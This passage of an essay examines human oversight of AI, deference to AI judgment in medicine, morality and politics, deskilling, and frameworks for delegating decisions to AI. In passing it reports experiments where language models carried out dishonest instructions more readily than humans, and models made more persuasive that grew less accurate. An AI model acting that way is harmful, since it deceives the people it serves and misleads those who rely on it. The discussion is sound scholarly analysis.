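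The word "effectively" sets a high standard, but Article 14 does not specify how many mistakes overseers have to catch. Suppose a computer program that decides welfare claims is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, and an official reviews every decision. If she wrongly overrules 1 percent of its correct decisions, she introduces about ten mistakes for the one she might catch. Her review makes no sense if all the mistakes are equally bad, but it still makes sense if the program's mistake would leave a family without an income while hers only delay a payment.

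Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep the discretion to overrule an algorithm, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". He concluded that people are unable to provide the oversight these policies require, because they judge the quality of an algorithm's advice badly and often overrule it when they should follow it. He also argued that the policies do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can adopt a controversial algorithm, defend it by pointing to the official who has the final say, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

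Green's claim about human ability is too broad if it applies to oversight in general. In the 2024 analysis, people who were better than the AI at a task improved considerably on its performance. The claim is more convincing where the algorithm is more accurate than the official, which is also where a government has the best reason to use an algorithm. His point about legitimacy holds either way. A rule that gives an official the last word can reassure the public even if she never changes an outcome, and a government that can reassure the public this way has less reason to ask whether it should use the algorithm at all.

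### How to make oversight work

One reply to Green is that people oversee AI badly because they have bad tools. Autor and Manyika argue that a tool should either do a task so reliably that nobody has to supervise it, or help an expert who stays in charge. The worst kind of tool is built to replace the expert and falls just short, which leaves her as the last safeguard without helping her do that job well.

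Autor and Manyika's main example is Air France Flight 447. In June 2009, on the way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, the plane's airspeed sensors froze over. The autopilot switched itself off, as its designers intended, and handed a flyable aircraft to startled pilots who had little recent practice in flying by hand. Faced with at least nineteen warning and caution messages, they stalled the plane, and everyone on board died. Autor and Manyika prefer the head-up display, which shows the plane's direction, speed and pitch on a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight. Since the pilot is flying the whole time, there is no sudden handover if the display fails. Airlines have found that planes have fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with these displays than when they use automatic landing.

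We can't tell from one crash how many crashes autopilots have prevented. Autor and Manyika also accept that collaborating with a car's gearbox would be ridiculous. Their case depends, too, on a forecast that AI will not be ready to replace experts for most of the next decade. If a program became reliably better than an expert at the whole job, keeping the expert in charge could make the results worse, even with a well-designed tool.

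Some design features do seem to help. Shi and colleagues cite research on fact-checking in which people relied on AI more sensibly when it gave them search results and evidence without its own verdict. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which reanalyses the 2024 data, suggests giving people explanations and telling them how their decisions turned out. Such feedback is easier to provide in some jobs than in others. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether she was right to overrule a program, but a fraud investigator may never learn that someone she cleared had committed fraud.

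Designing a system to discourage deference does not always work, though. Shi and colleagues showed their groups the three candidate answers in random order and hid the model's confidence so that people would not defer to its top-ranked answer. When that answer was wrong and one of the alternatives was right, people still rarely chose the right one. In one set of questions about lying, they did so only 11 percent of the time.

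Another reply is that people should review fewer decisions, but properly. Suppose a program makes 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong, and officials have time to check 200. If the program is usually less confident when it is wrong, the 200 decisions it is least confident about might include 60 of the mistakes. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, they will include about 20. Some breast-screening trials use a program's score in this way to decide which scans get a second reader.

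Xu and colleagues' results are closer to the bad case, since GPT-5-mini was about equally confident when it was right and when it was wrong. They also showed people the model's two most likely answers to the questions on which it was least confident. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, barely above the model's 37.7 percent. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions, and very little came from catching wrong ones.

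An agency could instead check 200 decisions at random. It would find only about 20 of the 100 mistakes, but it would learn roughly how often the program is wrong and whether its mistakes harm some groups more than others. The agency needs this information to decide whether to keep the program, and an official who reviews one case at a time cannot get it.

Green proposes moving oversight to that level. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it is suitable for the job and that the proposed human oversight works in practice. The public could then review the case and reject it. This places the burden on the people who chose the system, who are better able to carry it than an official with a heavy caseload.

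Institutional oversight has weaknesses. Tests take time, and meanwhile people live with the mistakes of the old system. Results from last year's program may also reveal little about this year's update. And if the program wrongly stops a family's benefits, the family needs someone to hear its case that week, however carefully the agency justified the program beforehand. An agency with institutional oversight therefore still needs an official to hear appeals, even if it no longer needs one to approve every decision.

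### Whether an AI can be a partner in the full sense

An AI can be a useful colleague in all these ways without anyone owing it anything. Scholars disagree about whether it could also be a partner with claims of its own. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, distinguishes between seeing AI as a competitor, a collaborator or a tool, and defends the tool view. On this view, an agent acts with forethought and intention and can reflect on what it does, which current machines cannot do. Margaryan cites critics who hold that collaborators must have similar status and be capable of comparable moral responsibility. Wei Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, takes the middle position that AI can be both a tool and a collaborator, provided that people keep the ultimate authority.

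The critics' requirement is too strict for working together in the ordinary sense. A shepherd and a sheepdog work together, though only the shepherd can make a promise. The dog also shows that a participant can have claims on others without being responsible for its actions. The shepherd owes it food and rest, but nobody can hold it responsible for a lost lamb. A partner in the full sense would have claims on others and also be answerable to them.

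Current AI systems do not seem able to answer for their decisions. Parks argues that when a decision harms someone, a human must be able to explain it, apologise and repair the damage. A chatbot can produce an apology, but it cannot pay compensation or lose its licence. Parks compares AI in caring work to a prosthesis, which is valuable because it restores a person's ability to act, not because it could act on its own.

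What people may expect from an AI probably depends on its role. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp and colleagues (2025) note that human relationships have different norms about who gives orders, who cares for whom and who has to give something in return. A boss may give orders to an employee, for example, but not the other way round. They ask which of these norms should carry over when an AI acts as an assistant, a tutor or a romantic partner. Some seem not to, because an AI doesn't get tired and, on their account, has no conscious experience. An employer doesn't owe it time to rest, as they would a human assistant. Norms about what the human is owed carry over more easily. A student can reasonably expect an AI tutor to be honest with her, although if it isn't, she will have to complain to the company that made it.

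Whether people could owe anything to the AI itself depends mainly on whether it has interests. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or "robustly agentic", which means roughly that they pursue goals of their own in a sophisticated way, and that either might be enough for them to matter morally. It does not claim that any current system has interests. It asks AI companies to acknowledge the issue, begin assessing their systems for signs of consciousness and robust agency, and prepare policies for treating them appropriately. These requests are modest enough that a fairly small probability that the systems have interests would justify them. Giving up something important to people would require much stronger evidence, because the sacrifice would be for nothing if the systems turned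 out to have no interests.

In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) argue that ethics should not wait for an answer about consciousness, which may never come, and that obligations arise from the relationships people form with AI. One of their cases is Replika, a companion app. According to a study they cite, users' mental health got worse after the company changed the app's personality. The case is good evidence that the company owed its users more care, but no evidence that anyone owed the app anything.

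People's sense that an AI is their partner is a poor guide here. Pasandi and Pasandi cite an experiment in which 1,163 participants thought an AI deserved more moral consideration if it had a body, behaved helpfully, made its own decisions or expressed emotion. A company can build all of these features into a product to help it sell.

If an AI turned out to have interests, people could still keep authority over it, just as parents owe a great deal to small children without letting them decide where the family lives. But Article 14 requires that people be able to stop a system for the sake of those it affects, and using that power might then also need to be justified to the system itself. This is uncertain, because stopping a program may not harm it if someone can later restart it exactly where it left off.

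## Deferring to AI: when its judgment should replace one's own

In the experiments on partnership, people working with an AI that outperformed them would usually have made fewer mistakes by always accepting its answer. Yet many people are uneasy about deferring to something merely because it has a better record. Philosophers have long argued about whether it is rational to defer in this way to governments, doctors and priests, and much of the debate about AI starts from their answers.

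### Authority among people

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz defends his answer to the old question of how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another person's. According to his "normal justification thesis", people normally have reason to accept someone's authority if doing so makes them comply better with the reasons that already apply to them. For example, a family in a burning building already has reason to leave by the safest route. If the fire chief knows the building and they don't, they will do better by following her directions than by working out a route themselves.

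Raz thought such an order gives the family a reason to go where the chief says and a further reason not to act on their own hunches about the back stairs. If they merely weighed the order against their hunches, they would sometimes take the back stairs and lose the benefit of her knowledge.

Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, explains two limits that Raz placed on deferring to an authority. First, following the authority must matter more than deciding for oneself. A computer program might be better than a woman at predicting which of two men would make her happy, but she could still reasonably want to choose her own husband. Second, people must be able to find out that the authority is legitimate, though Kirby points out that parts of Raz's work seem to omit this requirement. The requirement matters a great deal for AI, because a hospital has little reason to defer to a program if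 only the company selling it has seen the test results.

The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff held that a rational person must always act on her own moral assessment, and concluded that no political authority is legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) presents Raz's theory as a reply to him. Raz argued that people still rely on their own judgment when they decide whose authority to accept, just as they do when they decide to use a technical device.

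Darwall (2011) raises a different objection in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, arguing that better compliance is the wrong kind of reason for authority. A man who would do better by following his sister's financial advice may be foolish to ignore it, but that hardly gives her a right to order him to buy bonds. This seems correct, and it applies to AI too. A program's accuracy can give a doctor a reason to accept its diagnosis, but any duty she has to accept it comes from the hospital.

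Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's theory from action to belief. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she explains that people are justified in treating someone else's belief as authoritative if they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by adopting it than by working the matter out themselves. She defends preemption, the view that the authority's belief should then replace a person's own reasons. According to Baril's review of her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, she counts even thermometers and satellite navigation as authorities. The thermometer illustrates preemption, because nobody who feels warm but reads 12 degrees concludes that the temperature is somewhere in between.

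### When it pays to overrule a better judge

The main argument for preemption is about track records. If you accept the judgment of someone who makes fewer mistakes than you do, your rate of mistakes falls to theirs, and mixing in your own opinion can only raise it again.

Suppose a woman answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70 percent of the time, an AI answers them correctly 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 questions, they will both be right on about 63 and both be wrong on about 3. They will disagree on the other 34 or so. The AI will be right in about 27 of those disagreements and she will be right in about 7, or roughly a fifth of them.

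If she always follows the AI, she will be right 90 times. If she overrules it at random in just one of every ten disagreements, she will get about 2 fewer answers right. In practice, they both tend to get hard questions wrong, so she will probably be right in even fewer than a fifth of the disagreements.

The same argument applies to degrees of confidence. In an example from Popowicz's *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, an authority is 78 percent confident of something that a layperson has reasons to doubt. If the layperson gives his doubts any weight, he will end up below 78 percent, even though the authority was more likely than him to choose the right level of confidence.

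But accuracy varies between questions, and the woman should overrule the AI on any question where she is more accurate than it is. Suppose she has special evidence on a quarter of the questions and gets 95 percent of those right, while the AI still gets 90 percent right. When they disagree about one of these, she will be right about two-thirds of the time. If she trusts herself on that quarter and the AI on the rest, her overall score will rise from 90 to just over 91 percent. If she feels 95 percent sure on that quarter but is right only 80 percent of the time, the same policy will lower her overall score to 87.5 percent.

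Special evidence is usually something the AI had no access to. Popowicz contrasts a layperson asking the physicist Peter Higgs about subatomic particles with a patient seeing her doctor. Nothing the layperson has noticed about everyday objects is likely to help Higgs, but the patient has direct knowledge of her own symptoms. Similarly, a radiologist may know that a shadow on a scan is a scar from an operation that the AI has no record of. A vague feeling that the AI is wrong is not special evidence unless she has checked how often such feelings are right.

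It can be hard to tell whether an authority has already considered one's reasons. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully calculated that he should pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense and told him to fly a different route at 5,500 feet, without explaining why. Bocheński eventually followed him. Jäger uses the story to show that an authority may never have considered a layperson's reasons, even good ones. Even so, Bocheński was probably right to follow, because he had no reason to think that his calculations covered something that the instructor's experience of the route did not.

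Still, preemption goes too far in requiring people to set aside their own reasons completely. In the example with 100 questions, the AI is right about 95 percent of the time when the woman agrees with it, but only about 79 percent of the time when she disagrees. If she ignored her own opinion, she would be 90 percent confident in both cases. Jäger reports a similar argument by Katherine Dormandy, who holds that an authority's belief together with an independent reason supports a conclusion better than the authority's belief alone.

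A doctor's disagreement with a program matters when there is time to find out more. If she has to choose at once, she should follow the program. But the program is more than four times as likely to be wrong when she disagrees with it as when she agrees, so disagreement gives her a much better reason to order another test. Her opinion is therefore worth having even if it should never override the program by itself.

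### Lange's rule for deferring to AI

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange argues against preemption for AI. He thinks AI makes three standard objections to preemption more serious, although preemption may look even more attractive for AI than for human experts because a program does not get tired.

The first objection is that authorities do not know everything. Lange worries that an AI system's success will make it look infallible, so users will assume it has already taken their reasons into account. Another objection is that people in a corrupt community will choose corrupt authorities, and preemption then requires them to stop thinking for themselves. AI systems can make this worse by shaping what people see without their noticing. Lange adds that AI systems do not hesitate or express doubt, so users get fewer warnings that something is wrong.

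The last objection is that a person who replaces good reasons with someone else's unexplained conclusion understands less than before. People can often reconstruct how a human expert reached a conclusion, but many AI systems give only an output. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of such an output cannot explain her diagnosis.

These worries apply more to image classifiers than to chatbots, whose answers come with reasons and often with statements of uncertainty. That is only partly reassuring, because the stated reasons may not be what produced the answer. But Lange's comparison leaves out one advantage of AI. A hospital can run a program on 10,000 old scans with known outcomes, a test that hardly any doctor has taken, and publish the error rate. This should stop anyone from thinking the program infallible.

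Lange says users should weigh the AI's output with their other reasons, and he turns this total evidence view into a rule with four conditions. Suppose a dermatologist uses a program that examines photographs of moles. She should withhold or reconsider her deference if the question is outside the domain in which the program has been validated, for example because its developers tested it only on adults and her patient is a child. She should do the same if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, such as missed cancers on dark skin, or if a comparably reliable doctor or program reaches a different diagnosis. Finally, she should do so if she has independent evidence that the program plausibly did not take into account, such as the patient's report that the mole bled yesterday, which the photograph doesn't show. If none of these conditions holds, she defers.

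This probably doesn't differ much from preemption in practice. A defender of preemption can accept three of the conditions, since they concern whether the program is a reliable authority on the question at all. Zagzebski herself agrees that a patient should stop treating a doctor as an authority if the doctor suddenly tells the patient to take 4,000 pills a day.

Only the condition about new evidence gives weight to the dermatologist's own reasons about the mole. Constantin and Grundmann, defenders of preemption whose view Jäger discusses, reply that if a layperson has a method at least as good as the authority's, the question no longer belongs to the authority's domain. Jäger objects that an astronomer who correctly predicts that a comet will be visible would then lose her authority over anyone who looks up and sees it. That would be odd, but the dispute is about what to call the case, since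 both sides agree that the person should believe what he sees.

So Lange's rule and a careful version of preemption would nearly always lead the user to the same answer. They differ in how confident she should be and how much work she has to do. The dermatologist has to examine the patient herself to know whether she has evidence that the program lacked. Lange thinks this will also preserve her skills, though he offers no measurements.

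She can also be wrong in her own examination, and if she overrules the program wrongly as often as rightly, checking gains her nothing. Lange's last condition is useful only if people can learn to tell real evidence from mere confidence. This seems hard, judging by the radiologists who overruled a program's confident judgments and followed its uncertain ones.

Lange accepts that few current systems are reliable enough, and transparent enough about their errors, to deserve deference under his rule. He thinks narrow medical imaging programs come close if they have gone through rigorous clinical testing.

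### Whether an AI can be an authority at all

Philosophers disagree about whether the word "authority" applies to AI. Some hold that an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for them, while others hold that it only has to be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. Rico Hauswald's *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) argues that AI systems can qualify, and Lange agrees.

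Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) disagree in *Experts or Authorities*, arguing that expertise requires a kind of understanding that AI systems lack. They say a person who uses an AI system properly can form a "hybrid" agent with it that can be both an expert and an authority. But in the experiments on partnership, the hybrid was often less accurate than the AI alone. If the point of deferring is to believe fewer falsehoods, it would be strange to defer to a less reliable hybrid instead of the AI because only the hybrid understands the subject.

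Understanding matters more when people want something besides a correct answer. Jäger describes a "Socratic authority" as someone who may not know the answer but helps others see how their reasons fit together. A student who wants to understand a proof needs this kind of help, while a patient with appendicitis mostly needs the right diagnosis.

Some philosophers also think that telling someone something is partly an offer of assurance, as in "take my word for it". Unlike a program, a person who gives her word can be blamed if it turns out to be false. On this view, an AI's output is evidence, like a thermometer reading, and any assurance has to come from the company that sells the AI.

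*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI and testimony, argues that revising concepts such as authority to suit AI, as Hauswald does, helps little with the important questions. That seems right for the question of whether to defer. A doctor needs to know how often the program is wrong and about which patients, and she cannot learn this by calling it an authority.

### Deferring on moral questions

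Saying "Eating meat is wrong. I have no idea why, but my phone says so" seems much stranger than saying "It will rain tomorrow. I have no idea why, but my phone says so." Sarah McGrath discussed this contrast between moral and other questions in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009). By "pure" she meant deference on the moral question itself. It isn't odd, though, to change one's mind about meat because a farmer has explained how pigs live.

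In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills attributed the contrast to the importance of moral understanding. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to tell his friend that her husband is having an affair. It says yes, and he tells her. Even if telling her was right, he cannot explain to her why he did it, and he is no better prepared for the next such decision. He also deserves less credit than someone who told her because he saw that she was planning her life around a lie.

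McGrath later stressed another difference: we have no independent way to check who is good at answering moral questions. A hospital can compare a program's readings with biopsies, but a user testing a chatbot's moral advice has to compare it with her own moral opinions, the same ones she was thinking of replacing. This undermines the track-record argument at its first step, because nobody can establish the 70 and 90 percent figures.

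Zagzebski thinks that people can still recognise moral wisdom, and she names Socrates, Jesus and the Buddha as examples. Her second test is whether a belief taken from the authority is more likely to survive one's own careful reflection. Someone could apply this test to a chatbot by asking whether she still agrees with its advice a month later. But advice can survive because it was wise or because it was persuasive, and she may not be able to tell which. Baril doubts the idea for a different reason, which is that working out one's own moral and religious beliefs may be an important part of living well.

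Other philosophers defend moral deference. Paulina Sliwa, in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012), pointed out that people often ask friends for moral advice, which is sensible when they suspect their own interests are distorting their judgment. David Enoch, in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), argued that a person who insists on thinking for herself may be putting others at risk. If a manager would treat her staff more fairly by following someone else's judgment, it seems self-indulgent to treat them less fairly for the sake of her own moral understanding.

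Enoch's argument is convincing when there is good reason to think that the adviser has better judgment. The manager may have watched a wise friend make decisions for twenty years and seen how they turned out for the people affected. With an AI, she may have only the impression that its answers sound thoughtful, and experiments suggest that this impression is easy to create. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025), Americans compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher who writes the New York Times's ethics column. They rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful, but these ratings don't establish whether it was better.

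People may also defer on moral questions without realising it. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports that ChatGPT, when asked whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, sometimes argued for it and sometimes against. The researchers then showed one of its answers to each of 767 Americans and asked for their own view. People's judgments moved towards the answer they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80 percent said they would have made the same judgment without it. Newer models may be more consistent, but that would not make people any better at noticing the influence.

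A user can avoid most of these problems by asking an AI for the considerations on each side and then deciding for herself, which is partnership. The considerations may still be slanted, but she can examine each one. She will also be able to explain her decision, and the AI may well think of something she missed.

### Deferring on political questions

If an AI system became better than any government at choosing policies, a simple application of Raz's thesis would suggest that citizens should obey it, because they would then comply better with the reasons that apply to them. Rondel argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* (2012) that the thesis cannot explain why democratic decisions have authority. People usually think an election binds the losers because everyone had a vote, even if a committee of experts would have chosen better.

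John Danaher applied this kind of worry to computers in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where "algocracy" means rule by algorithm. He argued that even a public decision with good results is legitimate only if the people it affects can take part in making it and understand the reasons for it. As governments rely more on algorithms that people cannot follow, they may get better results but lose legitimacy. Danaher built on the philosopher David Estlund's criticism of rule by experts, that knowing better than others does not give anyone the right to rule them.

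Danaher considered two responses and was pessimistic about both. Governments could refuse to use such systems, but they would give up better decisions, which would make the refusal hard to sustain. Or they could try to keep people involved, through human review or explanations of what the algorithm does. But if an algorithm is useful because it finds patterns too complex for people to understand, a simple explanation will leave out much of what it does.

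One objection is that governments have always made decisions that most citizens cannot follow. Few voters could explain how a central bank sets interest rates. But the bank's governors give their reasons in public, other economists can dispute them, and parliament can change the bank's mandate. The decisions of an algorithm that nobody understands would be harder to dispute, although parliament could still replace the algorithm if its results were bad.

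A legislator can also defer to AI on only some parts of a decision. An AI might forecast how much a government would save by raising the retirement age to 68, and after a few years people could check whether it was right. Whether roofers should be able to retire earlier than lawyers is a moral question. If the AI recommends only "raise it to 68", its recommendation combines the forecast with an answer to the moral question, and a legislator who accepts it has deferred on both. She could avoid this by asking for forecasts of several options and leaving the choice between them to parliament.

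Voters can also defer to AI. If ten million people asked the same chatbot which party has the best policies and followed its advice, the election would count one opinion ten million times. Each voter might be better informed than before, but the government would learn much less from the vote about what its citizens want.

### What deferring does to people

Deferring to AI may change the person who defers, even when the AI is right. The best-known evidence about skill comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), which studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI program for spotting growths in the bowel. The doctors were experienced, and they then did some examinations with the program and some without it.

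The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the program arrived with those done in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, and it would mean that the same doctors missed growths in some patients that they would previously have found.

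But the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed. The centres did many more examinations in the later period, 1,382 compared with 795, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. Even with the program's help, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, also lower than before. That would be surprising if they had only become worse at working without it. The result is a good reason to run a randomised trial, but it is weak evidence of how large the loss of skill is.

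Skill loss would also make deference harder to reverse. If the woman who was right 70 percent of the time falls to 60 percent, she will be right in only about a seventh of her disagreements with the AI, giving her even more reason to follow it. Her decline does little harm while the AI is available and reliable, but serious harm if the system fails, a new kind of case appears, or a hospital needs someone able to judge whether next year's version is any good. If many people lost such skills, that would add to the loss of public knowledge.

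People may also be less honest when they hand decisions to AI. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Among those who had a machine do the reporting and told it only how far to favour profit over accuracy, between 12 and 16 percent were honest.

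The method of delegation made a large difference. Most people stayed honest when they had to write explicit rules for the machine, such as which number to report for each roll. People apparently find it easier to ask for profit than to write down a lie. The experiments also gave language models instructions in ordinary language, and the models were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest ones. Specific prohibitions reduced this but usually did not eliminate it.

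These people delegated to the AI without deferring to it, since they knew roughly what they wanted. The experiments are still relevant to deference, because someone who lets an AI decide how to reach a goal may accept methods she would have been ashamed to choose herself. A die game for small sums may exaggerate the effect, since the lie harms no particular person and puts no one's job at risk.

Finally, people may defer to an AI because it is convincing. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. But being persuasive is poor evidence of being right, since a champion debater can argue well for either side of a motion.

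An AI's persuasiveness may even be evidence that it is less reliable. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate. Someone who defers to an AI because its arguments seem good is therefore relying on a quality that developers can train into a system without making it more reliable. For medical scans and weather forecasts, she can look up how often the system has been right. Most moral and political questions have no such record, so she may have only the AI's persuasiveness to judge by.

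## Rules for choosing between constraint, partnership and deference

A hospital that accepts the arguments for constraining AI, partnering with it and deferring to it still has to decide which to do for a particular scan. Several groups have proposed ways to choose. Their proposals rely on much the same considerations but offer little help when those considerations conflict.

### What the frameworks ask

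The shortest rule, one of 23 principles named after a 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, is that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" in pursuit of goals that humans have set. It does not specify how they should choose. Ariel Conn asked several researchers about the principle for *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (2017). Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, found it unclear what would count as breaking it, since people build AI systems and in some sense delegate every decision to them. The philosopher Patrick Lin thought that the amount of control people need depends on the decision, which is true but does not identify which decisions need more.

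Greene took the principle to mean that people should have decided which decisions machines make. It therefore forbids handing over a decision that nobody chose to hand over. This happens, for example, if a radiologist gradually stops looking at the scans that a program has marked as clear, without anyone at the hospital having decided that she could.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave engineers a more detailed method. They divided a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and each stage can have its own level of automation. At the bottom of their ten-level scale, the computer offers no help. In the middle, it acts on its own suggestion only if a person approves. One level higher, it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time, and at the top it acts without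 human input. A screening programme could automate most of the analysis and still leave a doctor to decide which women to call back.

"A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" judges a design first by how it affects the operator's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. The machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision come second. A designer who looks only at the machine's accuracy will overlook what happens when somebody out of practice has to take over.

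*Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) proposes four factors that affect how much of a task people want to delegate to AI: a person's motivation to do the task herself, its difficulty, its risk, and her trust in the AI. Lubars and Tan collected 992 usable answers about 100 tasks from Americans on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person considered one task and chose whether to do it without AI, lead with the AI's help, help while the AI leads, or leave it to the AI.

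On average, people didn't prefer full automation for any task, and they most often chose to lead the task themselves with the AI's help. They were more willing to hand over scheduling a business meeting than reading a bedtime story to their child, even though they thought scheduling the meeting was riskier. Willingness to delegate correlated most strongly with trust in the AI's ability, at 0.52 for tasks people imagined doing themselves and 0.59 for tasks they would ask somebody else to do. None of the measures of risk had a statistically significant correlation with willingness to delegate.

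The result about trust is less informative than it looks, because trusting an AI to do a task reliably is almost the same as being willing to let it do the task. Each task also got only about five answers, all from years before ChatGPT. More importantly, preferences show what people will accept, which may not be what serves them best. If people do pay little attention to risk when they delegate, they need a rule that makes them consider it.

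*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, lists eleven characteristics of a task, including how serious a failure would be, how easily the result can be verified, whether its effects can be undone, and how subjective success is. The paper recommends delegating a task only when its result can be verified, and dividing tasks that don't meet this standard into smaller parts that do. Irreversible steps need stricter checks, so an agent may have more freedom to draft an email than to send it. An agent that delegates to other agents would at certain points have to accept full liability for what they do, or stop and ask a human for fresh authority.

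The verification rule suits software because programmers can test code. It works less well for a question such as "why are our customers leaving?", because someone could verify every figure in the answer and still not know whether the explanation is right.

The most abstract framework comes from Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*. It scores a society of humans and AI systems by the formula:

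J = αS + βU + γR + δD − λC

S stands for safety, U for how useful humans and AI systems are to each other, R for reversibility, D for the AI systems' freedom to develop, and C for conflict. The Greek letters are the weights. When uncertainty is high, AI systems should prefer actions that people can pause, roll back or correct, and humans should keep control of goals and of exceptions with large effects. In Chakraborty's simulations, an index of coexistence fell from 0.991 to 0.320 without governance and to 0.352 with too much of it. The equations assume that governance reduces conflict, so these figures are not evidence about real societies, and Chakraborty does not claim that they are.

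### The factors together

Seven factors cover most of what these frameworks consider. The table shows when each one favours deference, partnership or constraint.

| Factor | Favours deference when | Favours partnership when | Favours constraint when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reliability | The system is measurably better than the person | Each catches mistakes the other makes, and the person can tell whom to believe | Nobody has tested the system on this task |
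| Ease of checking | A long record shows how often the system is right | A person can check each result faster than she could produce it | Nobody can tell, even afterwards, whether it was right |
| Reversibility | Someone can easily undo a mistake | A person can step in before the harm is done | The effect is permanent and waiting is safe |
| Stakes | A mistake matters little, or the system's advantage saves lives | A mistake matters a lot and there is time to think | A single failure would be a catastrophe |
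| Dependence on values | The question is purely factual | The AI can supply facts and options for a person to weigh | People owe it to one another to decide, or citizens have not authorised the system |
| Accountability | Whoever chose the system can answer for its record | The person deciding can explain each decision | Nobody could fairly answer for the result |
| Effect on others | Those affected benefit, and widespread use does no extra harm | Those affected need a hearing | Others bear the risk without benefiting, or the harm grows as more people do the same |

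The table lists high stakes as a reason for both deference and constraint. High stakes make the other factors matter more, but do not by themselves favour any of the three relations. If a program reads scans better than doctors do, the seriousness of cancer is a reason to follow the program. But if nobody knows how a program behaves in a rare emergency, the seriousness of the emergency is a reason not to use it there.

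Other conflicts are harder to resolve. A program may be more accurate than a welfare officer but unable to provide an explanation to a family whose payments it stops. The most reliable hiring program may also be the worst one for every employer to use. A hospital that has a doctor check each of a program's results can lose accuracy if the doctor overrules the program too often.

None of the frameworks ranks the factors in a way that settles these conflicts. Parasuraman and colleagues evaluate a design's effects on the person before its reliability, but they give no rule that the first always outweighs the second. Chakraborty's weights could express a ranking, but the paper gives no method for setting them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* leaves the balance to the context and requires only that no available option be better than the chosen one in one respect and at least as good in all others.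 If one program is more accurate and another is easier to check, both pass this test.

The same paper comes closer to a ranking with its "safety floors", which are compulsory checks for certain kinds of task, such as financial transactions, that nobody may skip to save time or money. These floors suggest a reasonable way to use the table. Irreversibility, values and accountability can limit what a system may decide at all. Within those limits, people can find out how reliable the system is and choose between partnership and deference on that basis.

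This order avoids weighing a small gain in accuracy against a small chance of accidental war. But it should not be absolute, because a limit on irreversible decisions makes no sense when delay would cause equally irreversible harm, as when a patient's heart is failing.

### The people who do not choose

Most of these frameworks give little weight to effects on others, although those effects were the reason for thinking that separate choices need a common ethic. The Asilomar principle refers to goals that humans have chosen, without specifying which humans. Lubars and Tan asked whether failure would harm "my life or the lives of others", so the answers do not distinguish harm to the respondent from harm to others. Parasuraman and colleagues consider the consequences of a wrong decision, which may affect anyone, but their main criteria concern the operator.

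*Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (Herrmann, 2024) reviewed 18 papers on design guidelines and found that fairness matters particularly for people who are affected by a system but do not use it. Herrmann would let these people influence the system's results or even veto them. That could help an applicant wrongly rejected by one employer, though it would do less for someone rejected by fifty.

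*Intelligent AI Delegation* deals with this kind of harm most directly. It warns that reliance on a few underlying models could make many systems fail together, and that agents competing on price will skip expensive safety checks. But whoever delegates the task decides what to optimise, and the paper says only that the goals "may extend" to social ones such as preserving human skill. An employer that gains nothing from variety has little reason to make it a goal. Six of the factors in the table can guide a careful organisation acting alone, but the seventh often needs a regulator or an expectation that others will follow the same principle.

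### Breast screening

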